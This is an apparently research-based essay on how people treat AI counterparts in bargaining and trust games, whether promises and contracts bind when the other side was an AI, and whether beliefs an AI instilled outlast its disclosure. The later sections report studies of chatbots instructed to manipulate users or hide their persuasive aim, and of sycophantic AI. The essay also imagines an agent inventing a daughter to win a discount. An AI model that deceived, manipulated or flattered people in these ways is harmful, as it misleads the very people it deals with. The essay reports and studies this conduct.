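| | Presented as Human | Presented as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
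| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

The difference in average earnings is about 15 pence a round, or 18 percent. To see how much of it came from worse terms and how much from exclusion, we can change one factor at a time and hold the other at its average for the two labels:

- worse terms: (0.996 − 0.873) × 0.859 = £0.106
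- exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × 0.935 = £0.044

By this calculation, worse terms account for 71 percent of the AI's earnings gap and exclusion for 29 percent, the same split that Godazgar and colleagues report. In an earlier experiment with the same bargaining rules, women earned less than men, mostly because other players left them out. Guaranteeing a place in the negotiation would have closed most of the women's gap but less than a third of the AI's.

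Players offered "AI" opponents less from the start. When players presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, they initially offered the "human" 3.33 points and the "AI" 2.39. Players presented as AI also offered the "human" more, with opening offers of 3.23 and 2.58. Even when all three players accepted a deal, the "AI" players earned about 12 pence less.

Labelling players as AI seems to have redistributed earnings more than it reduced them. Average earnings were £0.805 in groups where everyone appeared as human and £0.768 where everyone appeared as AI. The gap between players presented as human and those presented as AI within mixed groups was much larger, at 22 pence when most players appeared as human and 12 pence when most appeared as AI. Players presented as human earned more in mixed groups than in all-human ones, presumably because they could underpay those presented as AI.

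Godazgar and colleagues had expected people to be kinder to an AI that acted for someone else. They told some participants that the AI players were autonomous agents, and others that another player might have delegated decisions to an AI. The gap was 16 pence in the first group and 15 pence in the second. There was little sign that mentioning a person behind the AI helps, though the experiment can't rule out a small difference. Someone who sends an openly labelled agent to bargain could therefore lose money, which makes it harder to decide what such an agent should disclose.

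### When the penalty shrinks

The gap showed no clear sign of closing over the ten rounds, although people had time to get used to their partners. But Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, found that people do change their minds when the AI proves trustworthy.

In their version of the trust game, one player could ask two candidates a question, then either chose one of them or kept the money. The chosen candidate received 30 points and could return any number of them. The first player met a different pair in the next round. Some candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in the first study these returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the humans.

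In that study, players chose unlabelled bots no more often than humans, although the bots paid back much more. Players credited humans with some of the bots' generosity and blamed bots for human stinginess. Labels changed this in a second study. Players chose a labelled bot 36 percent of the time and a human 53 percent in the first two rounds, but in the second half of the game they chose the bot 54 percent of the time and the human 39 percent.

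This doesn't contradict the bargaining result, because GPT-4o was a better partner, while the "AI" players in Godazgar's groups were ordinary people, so participants there had no generosity to discover. Disclosure seems to hurt a good AI partner at first and help it later, so an agent that meets each customer only once would mostly be hurt by it.

Jiang's players were choosing whom to rely on, though, and choosing a partner who pays well is different from treating that partner well. In the early rounds, for example, players preferred to give their money to a human, even though they already expected the labelled bots to return at least as much as humans.

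Conversation also seems to increase cooperation with an AI. Anwar and Georgalos had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and told them what it was. Without chat, people cooperated in 49 percent of rounds. They cooperated in 84 percent when they could chat with the AI before each new game, and in 85 percent when they could chat before every round. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less often than those who chatted with the AI, though by the last three games the difference could have been due to chance.

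The comparison with human partners is imperfect because the two groups came from different universities, and people had two minutes to chat with the AI but 40 seconds with a human. Anwar and Georgalos also had no group of human pairs who couldn't chat, so they can't say whether chatting removed a penalty against the AI or whether this game would have had one at all. Since cooperating is in a player's own interest, the chat may have worked by making clear what the AI would do, without creating any sense of duty. GPT-5.2 wrote long messages about strategy, nearly always opened by cooperating, and rarely defected first.

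In a third setting, the label may have no effect because nobody can see what the AI did. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, put three people in a group with a computer-controlled player labelled either human or AI. Cooperation followed the group's behaviour, not the label. Members received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, so they could not reward or punish the AI separately. The result may not apply to a negotiation, where each side knows what the other has offered.

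### Refusing an AI's offer

People can treat an AI worse than a person by giving it less or by rejecting an offer they would have accepted from a human. The evidence that they reject such offers is weaker than the evidence that they give less.

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), participants judged how appropriate most others would find a choice, and earned a bonus if they matched the most common answer. This method measures shared norms better than it measures private opinions. The AI in these scenarios always acted on behalf of a person.

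In an experiment, 1,153 people in the UK judged how appropriate it was to divide £10 in different ways in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say. They considered an equal split the most appropriate whether a person or an AI made the decision. But they were stricter with the AI, rating eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when it chose them. These included the equal split and every split that favoured the person the AI acted for.

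A further 1,505 people in the United States judged refusals in the ultimatum game. They found it more acceptable to refuse a generous offer from an AI than from a human, but no more acceptable to refuse a low one. Niszczota and Antoniou think respondents may have wanted to be fair to the person the AI represents, whose money it is giving away. However, refusing would leave that person with nothing, so respondents may instead have thought that an AI's overgenerous offer was a mistake that nobody had to honour.

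People's choices may differ from what they say is acceptable. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people refused low offers more often when they came from an AI than from a human, but refused generous offers from an AI less often. That experiment used repeated games and real choices, which may explain the difference.

Real choices in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) fit the norms better. The 78 participants at the University of Osaka took turns making offers over 100 points, and there was less to gain after each refusal. One group bargained with other people and another with GPT-5.4. A third group also faced GPT-5.4, but the AI's earnings could decide what a human participant received.

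People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to other humans and 38.2 points to the AI. They proposed an equal split 27 times out of 130 to humans, but only 9 times to the AI. They accepted offers below 50 points at almost the same rate from both, 85 percent from humans and 86 percent from the AI.

When the AI's earnings could go to a person, acceptance rose to 98 percent, but opening offers stayed at 38.3. Neither Fu and colleagues' participants nor the bargainers in Godazgar's groups offered the AI more when there was a person behind it. They may have been less willing to refuse its offers, perhaps because a refusal visibly destroys somebody's money, while a low offer only leaves that person with less.

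I would not rely on that contrast yet, because the 26 people in each group made several decisions apiece, and the simple test used to compare the groups treats every decision as independent. The instructions also never stated outright that another participant could lose money. People had to infer this from being told that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings.

### When a human negotiator has had AI help

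Bahmani (2026), in *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, tested how people respond when they believe the person making the offers has had help from AI. In a laboratory study, 115 business students negotiated a deal between two technology firms. Some had heard beforehand that their counterpart had trained with AI and might have an AI assistant. None of the counterparts had actually used AI, so any effect could come only from the belief.

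Hearing about the AI had no significant overall effect on how many points people won. Women who had heard about it scored 94 points, compared with 112 for women who had not, while men scored about the same either way. The difference for women only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the reported standard errors imply about 16 women in each group. Bahmani suspected that the news made women worry about confirming a stereotype, but measures of that worry did not explain the result. A larger online study gave mixed results, again with no overall effect.

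These scores measure how well people bargained against a counterpart who had AI help, not how fairly they treated that counterpart. A negotiator who does worse after learning about the help may be intimidated, or may have adjusted her demands because she thought her opponent was better prepared. The study shows that disclosure can harm the person who receives it as well as the person who makes it.

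### Guilt, or a sensible distinction?

Zhou and colleagues note in their review that people share less with artificial partners than with human ones even in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse anything. So although people might offer an AI less because they expect it to accept less, that can't be the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that exploiting a machine doesn't trouble people. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch titled a 2016 paper *People do not feel guilty about exploiting machines*. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner suggested looking for this pattern.

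In the pooled results of Zhou and colleagues, people were less generous towards artificial partners than towards human ones, a medium to large difference, and less morally engaged with them, a small to medium difference. Strategic choices in economic games, where players have to take each other's interests into account, did not differ significantly. People seem to treat an AI much like a person when doing so benefits them, but less so when it would mean being generous with nothing in return.

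An AI that plays for itself doesn't need money. In Fu and colleagues' second group, participants knew that the AI's points would never become anybody's money, so keeping more for themselves deprived nobody. Feeling no guilt about that is reasonable, and it would be odd to call it unfair or biased.

The same defence fails when the AI acts for a person. Dvorak's participants knew that a human would receive whatever ChatGPT won, but they still behaved less generously. Godazgar's participants who bargained with a supposed AI delegate also had reason to think they were underpaying somebody. Perhaps the person behind the AI was too remote for them to feel guilty, or perhaps they thought that someone who sends a machine to negotiate deserves less. Godazgar and colleagues leave open how much of their gap comes from such moral judgments and how much from expectations about how an AI would bargain.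 They could separate the two by asking players what they thought each opponent would accept, and by adding a round in which opponents could not refuse.

### A debt people already feel

All the players in these experiments who knew they faced an AI knew it before they acted. The results therefore show what people think they owe an AI, and not how they revise a debt that they already feel. Usman had agreed a price for a keyboard before he learned that Muse had written the messages. If he had found out on the way to the seller's home, would he have felt free to turn back? (Whether the law would have let him is a separate matter.)

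Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people learn that their partner is an AI after making an agreement but before carrying it out. The closest evidence is about promises to partners people already knew were machines. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier work in which people broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a human. Anwar and Georgalos report that players kept 94 to 98 percent of their commitments to cooperate. That figure covers both people's and the AI's commitments, and the AI was very reliable, so it doesn't show how often people kept their word.

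An adapted trust game could fill the gap. Each participant would chat with a partner and promise to return half of whatever they received. The partner would then send 10 points, the experimenter would triple them, and the participant would decide how many of the 30 to give back. The same AI would play the partner every time, and its winnings would always go to the same real person, so that learning about the AI would not change who lost out. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four groups:

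- They believe throughout that the partner is human.
- They learn about the AI before the chat.
- They learn after making the promise, but before the partner sends anything.
- They learn after receiving the money, but before returning any.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people return 15 points to a partner they believe is human and 12 to one they knew from the start was an AI. If those who find out at the last moment return 9, the concealment penalty is 3 points, and people evidently feel that the deception releases them from their obligation. If they return 14, the penalty is −2, and they would be keeping a promise to an AI because they had made it in good faith, or repaying a favour because they had already received it. The group that learned before the money arrived would help to tell these explanations apart, since its members had made a promise but not yet received a favour.

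People who know from the start that their partner is an AI may be less willing to promise anything, so if the experiment compared only those who promised, it would compare different kinds of people. Requiring everyone to accept the same written agreement before playing would solve this, although people may feel less bound by a promise they had to make. Participants who believe their partner is human should also receive a neutral message when others learn that theirs is an AI, in case the interruption itself affects what they return.

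A study testing whether people bargain differently after finding out late that their counterpart was an AI would need to be fairly large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each. The bargaining gap in Godazgar's study was 0.44 standard deviations, which would take about 83 people per group to detect. If the effect of finding out late is half as big, detecting it would take about 330 per group.

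A simpler study could build on the debriefing that Godazgar and colleagues already gave. At the end, they told participants that every "AI" had been a person, the reverse of what Usman discovered. People who had kept an extra point or two from what they thought was a machine learned that they had taken it from somebody like themselves. They had already completed the questionnaire, so it could not record their reaction. Offering them a chance to give back some of their bonus after the debriefing would show whether people can feel guilty later, and so whether a sense of obligation depends on what they believed when they acted or on what they know now.

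## Does a promise or contract still bind when the other side was an AI?

Economic games can measure what people feel they owe an AI or the person behind it, but not what they actually owe, which depends on what makes a promise binding and on the law.

Take a seller who has listed a child's bicycle for $200. She gets a message from "Alex", whose daughter turns eight on Saturday and who can't afford the full price. The seller promises to hold the bicycle for Alex until Friday at $150. On Thursday she learns that Alex was an AI agent, and another buyer offers her $200. Three different things could have been going on:

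- **True story.** A father asked the agent to find a bicycle, and his daughter does turn eight on Saturday.
- **Invented story.** A man wants the bicycle but has no daughter. The agent made her up to get a lower price, and he doesn't know.
- **No buyer.** Nobody wants the bicycle. A company is running the agent to see how far sellers will drop their prices.

### Who can hold her to the promise

A promise is owed to a particular person, the promisee, unlike the duty not to injure others, which everyone has. *A Simple Theory of Promising* (Owens, 2006) argues that a promise gives the promisee the right to require what was promised. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had expressed this idea in 1955, writing that the promisee gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the other person does in that one matter (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises*, 2008).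 The promisee can also give up this authority and release the promisor from the promise.

If the story is true, the father is the one who can release the seller from her promise. She owes the bicycle to him, even if she owes nothing to the AI, just as a restaurant that takes a booking from a secretary owes the table to the secretary's boss. She promised the bicycle so that a girl could have one on her birthday, and the girl still needs it.

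The seller could be bound to the father even though she has never dealt with him. Most theories of promising require uptake, meaning that the promisee accepts the promise or at least knows of it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of relaxing this condition. Albrecht argues that a parent who makes a promise to a young child can accept it on the child's behalf. Hallie Liberto argues that uptake can come after the obligation has begun, so the promisee may be absent, or not yet identified, when someone makes the promise. The father's case is easier than either of these, because he chose the agent to deal for him and can accept the promise himself when the agent reports back.

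The timing matters more on theories that base the duty on expectations. T. M. Scanlon holds, roughly, that if someone wants assurance that you will do something and you deliberately give it, you must do it unless they release you or you have a special justification. Once the agent has told the father about the bicycle, he may stop looking for another. Until then he expects nothing, so it is harder to explain on Scanlon's theory why the seller would wrong him by selling the bicycle to someone else.

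If there is no buyer, nobody seems to hold the right. The company never wanted the bicycle, and the AI could hold the right only if keeping the promise could matter for the AI's own sake. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, argue that a promise to someone has to build on a reason to act for that person's sake, such as their welfare, wishes or autonomy. An agent with no welfare or wishes of its own provides no such reason. People who think that some AI systems do have interests may disagree, but they would still have to explain how this AI would benefit from getting the bicycle.

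Promises to the dead are a possible counterexample, since many people feel bound by what they promised a dying friend, even though the friend can no longer expect or require anything. But the friend was alive to receive the promise and had wishes about what would happen afterwards. There was never anyone behind Alex who wanted the bicycle, so although the seller tried to make a promise, there was nobody to receive it.

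### When the story was invented

The invented story is the hardest of the three cases. A real person wants the bicycle, but the seller agreed to the price because they believed the story.

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that a promise obtained by fraud does not bind if both sides understood it to depend on the false statement. "I'll hold it for your daughter's birthday" is probably such a promise. If the seller just wrote "OK, $150 until Friday", her promise stated no condition. Sidgwick thought most people would still excuse her if she clearly would not have promised without the false statement. He was less sure when the falsehood was one consideration among several, and even less sure when the other side had only hinted at something false or kept quiet about a relevant fact. On his view, the invented daughter gives the seller a much better excuse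 than the agent's silence about being an AI.

Riedener and Schwind give a reason why the daughter matters so much. When people make a promise, they communicate, openly or by implication, a reason for doing the thing for the promisee's sake. Riedener and Schwind call this reason the point of the promise, and argue that the duty lasts only as long as the point does. In one of their examples, Leo promises Karen a model ship because she collects them. Karen then loses interest, sells her collection and demands the ship for firewood, and Leo no longer has to give it to her. The point of the seller's promise was to help provide a birthday present for the daughter. If the daughter doesn't exist, the promise has lost its point, since the man's own wish for a cheap bicycle was not the reason the seller gave him the discount.

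They also argue that the duty depends on the evidence the promisor has. Learning that Alex was an AI is weak evidence that the daughter is invented, since an agent can pass on a true story as easily as a false one. The seller should therefore ask the buyer before taking the $200.

Other philosophers look at how the promisee behaved. In *Duress, Deception, and the Validity of a Promise* (2007), Owens compares two accounts of why deception can invalidate a promise. The fault account requires that the promisee acted wrongly in how he got the promise, while the injury account requires that he wronged the promisor in particular. Suppose the father told the seller the truth about his daughter, but by haggling he broke an oath to his wife. He wronged his wife and not the seller, so the seller's promise is invalid on the fault account but valid on the injury account.

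Neither account fits the case of the man with no daughter very well. He deceived nobody, and may even have told the agent to be honest. Unless the agent's falsehood counts as his, both accounts seem to leave the seller bound, even though the agent made up the story.

It seems fairer to let the seller withdraw the discount. The man chose to use the agent and would benefit from its falsehood, and he would lose only a price he would not have got honestly. If he insisted on $150 after learning how the agent got it, he would be profiting from a deception he knew about. The seller may still owe him some consideration, because he may have arranged to collect the bicycle. It would be enough for her to tell him what happened and offer him the bicycle at $200 before selling it to someone else.

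Offering the discount herself might also affect her reasons for honoring it. *Promising Under Duress* (Saprai, 2019) discusses Seana Shiffrin's view of promises made under threat. Shiffrin agrees with most philosophers that such a promise gives the person making the threat no right to anything, but argues that it can still change what the victim has reason to do if the victim proposed it. If deception works the same way, a seller who volunteered a discount might have some reason to honor it, though the buyer could not demand it. Coercion and deception are different enough that this is only a suggestion.

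### Thanks, confidences and favours

A promise about a bicycle made to an AI can pass to the person the AI represents, because he can use the bicycle. Other things that people give a counterpart they believe is human don't pass on so easily.

Suppose the seller replied an hour late and Alex answered, "No problem at all, you've been so kind." She was grateful for this patience and thanked Alex warmly. If she later learns that Alex was an AI, she has no reason to transfer her thanks to the father. He was at work and never knew he was waiting, so nobody had been patient with her. Her thanks were misplaced, but she lost nothing by giving them and has nothing left to repay.

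Confidences are more serious. Suppose Alex had talked about being a parent, and this led her to explain that she was selling the bicycle because her own son had died. She can't take this back, and here it is the father who has obligations to her. He may have a transcript of something she would not have told a machine, and he should not read more of it than he needs or pass it on. The fact that an AI has heard part of her story doesn't oblige her to tell him more.

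A favour lies in between. If the seller has already given away a helmet, the girl can wear it, and the gift has done what the seller wanted. If she had only said that she might look for one, the true story still gives her a good reason to look, but that reason disappears if there was no buyer. In each of these cases, finding out about the AI changes little if she was responding to a child's need. It matters more if she was responding to the patience or fellow feeling of the person she thought was writing to her, because that person didn't exist.

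### How an AI agent's messages can bind its user

The law enforces only some promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* quotes the standard American definition of a contract as a promise or set of promises "for the breach of which the law gives a remedy". US courts usually do not enforce a promise to hold a bicycle purely as a favour, because the other side has given nothing in return, though the seller may still have a moral duty to keep the promise. For the legal question, suppose Alex also agreed to buy the bicycle for $150, so that each side promised something to the other.

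The main American statute on such deals is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It covers private sales as well as business ones. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, two people's electronic agents can make a contract even if neither person knew of or reviewed what the agents did, and an electronic agent can also make one with an individual, as Alex did with the seller.

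The section on individuals gives an example in which the person knows, or has reason to know, that their actions will cause the electronic agent to complete the transaction. The seller didn't know she was dealing with an electronic agent. But the word "including" introduces the example, so it appears to describe one way of forming a contract rather than a requirement for every contract. If so, her mistake about Alex does not by itself prevent a contract from forming.

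The Act treats an electronic agent as a tool, so what the tool does counts as its user's act. The user's intention to make a contract comes from setting up the tool and using it. The father is therefore bound too. If the seller keeps the bicycle for him and turns down $200, he can't get out of the contract by saying he never read the messages.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes the same approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 and published with a guide. The Model Law is a template that has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the automated system did. Under article 7, the system's actions are attributed to whoever used it to take them, unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute them. To identify this person, a court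 can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

When there is no buyer, the seller seems to have no moral obligation to anyone. Legally, however, the company is the other party to the deal because it used the agent to make the offer, and the seller may be able to hold it to its $150 offer.

Under article 7, an action is still attributed to the user even if it was unexpected. Article 8, which is optional, allows an exception. Suppose the father wanted one bicycle, but the agent agreed to buy three. He could disown the deal if he could not reasonably have expected this and the seller knew or should have known that he didn't expect it. A seller who thinks she is writing to a person will usually assume that he means what he writes, so hiding the AI makes it harder for the person it represents to disown its mistakes. Disclosing the AI would at least give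 the seller a reason to check the order.

UNCITRAL considered requiring people to disclose that they were using an automated system, but decided to leave this to other laws.

### When the seller can withdraw

A contract can exist and still be voidable, meaning one side may cancel it. The usual reference for the American rules is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of case law that judges often follow although no legislature enacted it.

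A false statement makes a contract voidable if it led the other side to agree, the other side was justified in relying on it, and it was either fraudulent or material. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 162* (1981) defines a false statement as fraudulent if the person making it intends it to win agreement and knows that it is false or that they lack the grounds they claim for it. The statement is material if it would be likely to persuade a reasonable person to agree, or if the person making it knows that it would be likely to persuade the other side.

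Because a misrepresentation can be either fraudulent or material, the seller may not need to prove that anybody lied. Fraud by the man with no daughter would be hard to prove, since he knew nothing of the story, and it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to have known that the story was false. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a user's state of mind when an automated system acts for them, then left the question to judges. But a child's birthday is the kind of thing that persuades people to lower a price. If the agent's statements count as the man's own, the story was a material misrepresentation, and the seller can cancel even though he is innocent. The law therefore lets her cancel in a case where, under the fault and injury accounts, she seems to remain bound.

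A court might instead treat the story as coming from a third party. The seller could then still cancel, unless the man had already paid or otherwise relied on the deal in good faith. Either way, she should decide promptly, because if she learns the truth and still hands over the bicycle for $150, a court will probably find that she accepted the deal as it was.

If the story is true, her only complaint is that nobody told her about the AI. (The agent did write "my daughter", but that was also true if its messages count as the father's.) The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 161* (1981) covers when silence counts as a false statement. *Section C Misrepresentation Duress* (2013), a set of class notes from Valparaiso University, explains that people do not have to disclose every fact that might affect the other side's decision. But they must speak up when silence would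 make an earlier statement of theirs fraudulent, or when the other side is mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal and keeping quiet would be bad faith.

In an ordinary cash sale, the belief that a human typed the messages is probably not a basic assumption. The seller gets the same money for the same bicycle, and the same girl rides it. She would have a better case if the writer's identity were part of what she was bargaining for, as it would be for someone who paid for an hour's conversation with a counsellor. It would also help if she had asked whether Alex was a real person and the agent had said yes. The agent would then have made a false statement instead of staying silent, and her question would show that the answer mattered to her. She would still have to show that she agreed to the sale because of that answer.

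She might also argue that she was mistaken about whom she was dealing with. An offer meant only for one person can't be accepted by somebody else, so if she had offered the bicycle to her neighbour Alex and a stranger's agent had replied under that name, there might be no contract. But she had advertised to the public and knew nothing about Alex except what she read in the messages, so she would need the Restatement's rule on one-sided mistakes. This lets a party cancel if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and made the exchange materially worse for them, provided that they had not taken on the risk of being wrong. In addition, the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable (grossly unfair). The lie about a daughter could meet these conditions, since it cost the seller $50. If the story was true and an AI only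 relayed it, she lost nothing that she hadn't meant to give.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also lets people undo some deals if they made a slip while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the seller typed $15 when she meant $150, and the agent gave her no chance to catch or correct the error, she could undo the deal. She would have to notify the buyer promptly, return anything she had received and not have benefited from it. The right probably doesn't cover being wrong about who Alex was. It applies only when the other side used a machine, so a seller who never finds out about the AI won't know she has it.

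### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for what its AI told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to another page of the website that gave the correct policy.

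Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88, plus interest and fees, for the difference between the fares Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares.

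Rivers held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that costs them money when they reasonably rely on it. He did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. If the seller had turned away the $200 buyer because of something false that Alex told her, she could try a similar claim where similar rules apply. She would have to show that the man behind Alex owed her a duty of care, which was easy for an airline customer but may not be for someone selling a used bicycle to a stranger.

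Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, so the case did not involve a hidden AI. But nothing in Rivers's reasoning suggests that Air Canada would have done better by presenting the chatbot as an employee. A customer who believes an employee is answering has, if anything, more reason to rely on the answer.

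## Does the revelation undo the AI's influence, and does distrust spread?

A seller who cancels a deal because an AI made up the buyer's story can still sell her bicycle to someone else. It is harder to cancel a change of mind. If an AI has talked someone round on vaccines or fracking, that person may learn what was behind the arguments and go on believing them. (Nobody seems to have asked the r/ChangeMyView members whom the Zurich comments persuaded whether they changed back.)

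Psychologists use the term "belief perseverance" for a belief that outlasts the discrediting of whatever produced it. The classic demonstration is *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975). They asked students to pick the genuine suicide note from each of a series of pairs, then told some that they had got nearly every pair right and others that they had got most of them wrong. The researchers had fixed these scores in advance. Even after learning this, students given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students given low scores did.

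In a second experiment, observers who watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, also kept their first impressions of the students. But a longer debriefing that described belief perseverance and how it works generally corrected the students' views of themselves.

Ross and colleagues suggested that people think of reasons for a result while they still believe it. A student with a high score might remember being a good judge of character, and will still have that memory after learning the score was fake. An AI that argues with people gives them such reasons, so they don't have to think of their own.

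The students had no reason to believe the score once they knew that the researchers had invented it, but learning that an AI wrote a case for fracking doesn't change how strong the case is. Someone who still accepts it isn't necessarily making a mistake, but they are if their belief depended on the speaker, for example on an expert's judgement or on a personal story that never happened.

### Advice from an AI with a hidden motive

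In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) instructed an AI to steer 488 American participants towards something harmful, such as risky decisions about money. The participants knew from the start that they were talking to an AI, but they learned of its instructions only during the conversation or after it.

Each participant chose a topic they felt unsure about and sent the AI seven to ten messages. After the AI's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the screen tagged each manipulative reply, and participants could click to see the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 saw an ordinary chat window. Everyone learned the AI's true aim in a debriefing at the end.

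Before the debriefing, people without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, on a scale of 0 to 100, while those with warnings moved 3.3 points. Both groups also became about 11 points more confident in their answers. The warnings seem to have worked without provoking many confrontations, since fewer than one in twenty of the warned group's messages challenged the AI's motives.

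Participants rated the advice from 1 to 7 just before the debriefing and again just after it. A higher score for bias is worse.

| | First told at debriefing | Warned during the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 → 3.66 | 3.20 → 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| Plan to act on it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

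Opinions worsened in both groups. On accuracy, balance and bias, they worsened more among people who were first told at the debriefing. On the other two items, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The people who found out late started with a higher opinion of the advice than the warned group. Their opinion dropped after the debriefing, but on every item it was still higher than the warned group's had been before the debriefing. That looks like belief perseverance, though other differences between the groups could also explain it. The warned group saw tags pointing out evidence of manipulation in each reply, while the late group got only a short explanation. The conversations also differed, because the AI had instructions to back off when someone resisted. Showing the late group the same tags on their finished conversations would have made the comparison fairer.

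Smith and colleagues did not ask about the belief again after the debriefing, so we don't know how much of the 15-point shift remained. The nearest measure is people's intention to act on the advice, which fell by 0.61 points, or about a third of a standard deviation, among those who found out late. That is a small drop for people who had just learned that their adviser was working against them.

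### How a belief outlasts trust in its source

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues did measure beliefs after a late disclosure. Participants wrote short essays while an AI suggested how their sentences might continue. As in the advice experiment, they knew about the AI, but not that the researchers had set it to favour one side.

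In the first experiment, with 1,485 people, those who wrote about standardized testing with biased AI suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without help. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some learned of the AI's bias before writing and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

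Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or found that the AI's arguments came to mind more easily. In each case, by the time people learn of the bias, their belief rests on their own essay or on arguments they remember rather than on the AI, and the disclosure doesn't discredit either. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words, which fits the third explanation best, though these people may have written similar things in their own words.

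This also explains how people can lose trust in a source but keep the belief it led them to. Whether an adviser was honest is a separate question from whether standardized testing is fair, and people can answer the second without thinking about the adviser.

The AI's influence may grow again after the revelation. In persuasion research, the "sleeper effect" is an increase in the influence of a discredited message over time, for instance because people remember the argument but forget what was wrong with its source. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín, found that the increase was larger when people learned about the source after the message. Someone who discounts an argument on learning that it came from an AI might therefore find it more persuasive later. This is a prediction, because the autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects.

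### What people believe when they know from the start

In most experiments on AI and persuasion, participants learn about the AI at the start, and none of the experiments below measured beliefs after a late disclosure. But they can show how much persuasion depends on people not knowing that they are dealing with an AI. If an AI is equally persuasive when people know what it is, those who find out later have little reason to change their minds.

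Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group got no disclosure, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including what it would argue for and that it should hide its aim of persuading them.

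Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by 6.3 points when people had read the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and conceal that it was doing so. The label therefore made practically no difference, while revealing the chatbot's aim halved its influence.

The label had little chance to work, because 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. The result shows that reminding people of something they already know doesn't protect them, but it doesn't show what happens when someone who thought their counterpart was human learns the truth.

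Revealing a motive doesn't always reduce a chatbot's influence either. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points, and a chatbot presented as a bank's was just as influential despite its disclosed interest. Perhaps people learned little from this disclosure because they already expect a bank to push its own products, whereas they didn't expect an instruction to hide the aim of persuading them.

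In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI that took their side. Labels warning that the AI might agree too readily lowered trust slightly, but did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The labels also did not make people feel less understood by the AI, which may be why its flattery still influenced them.

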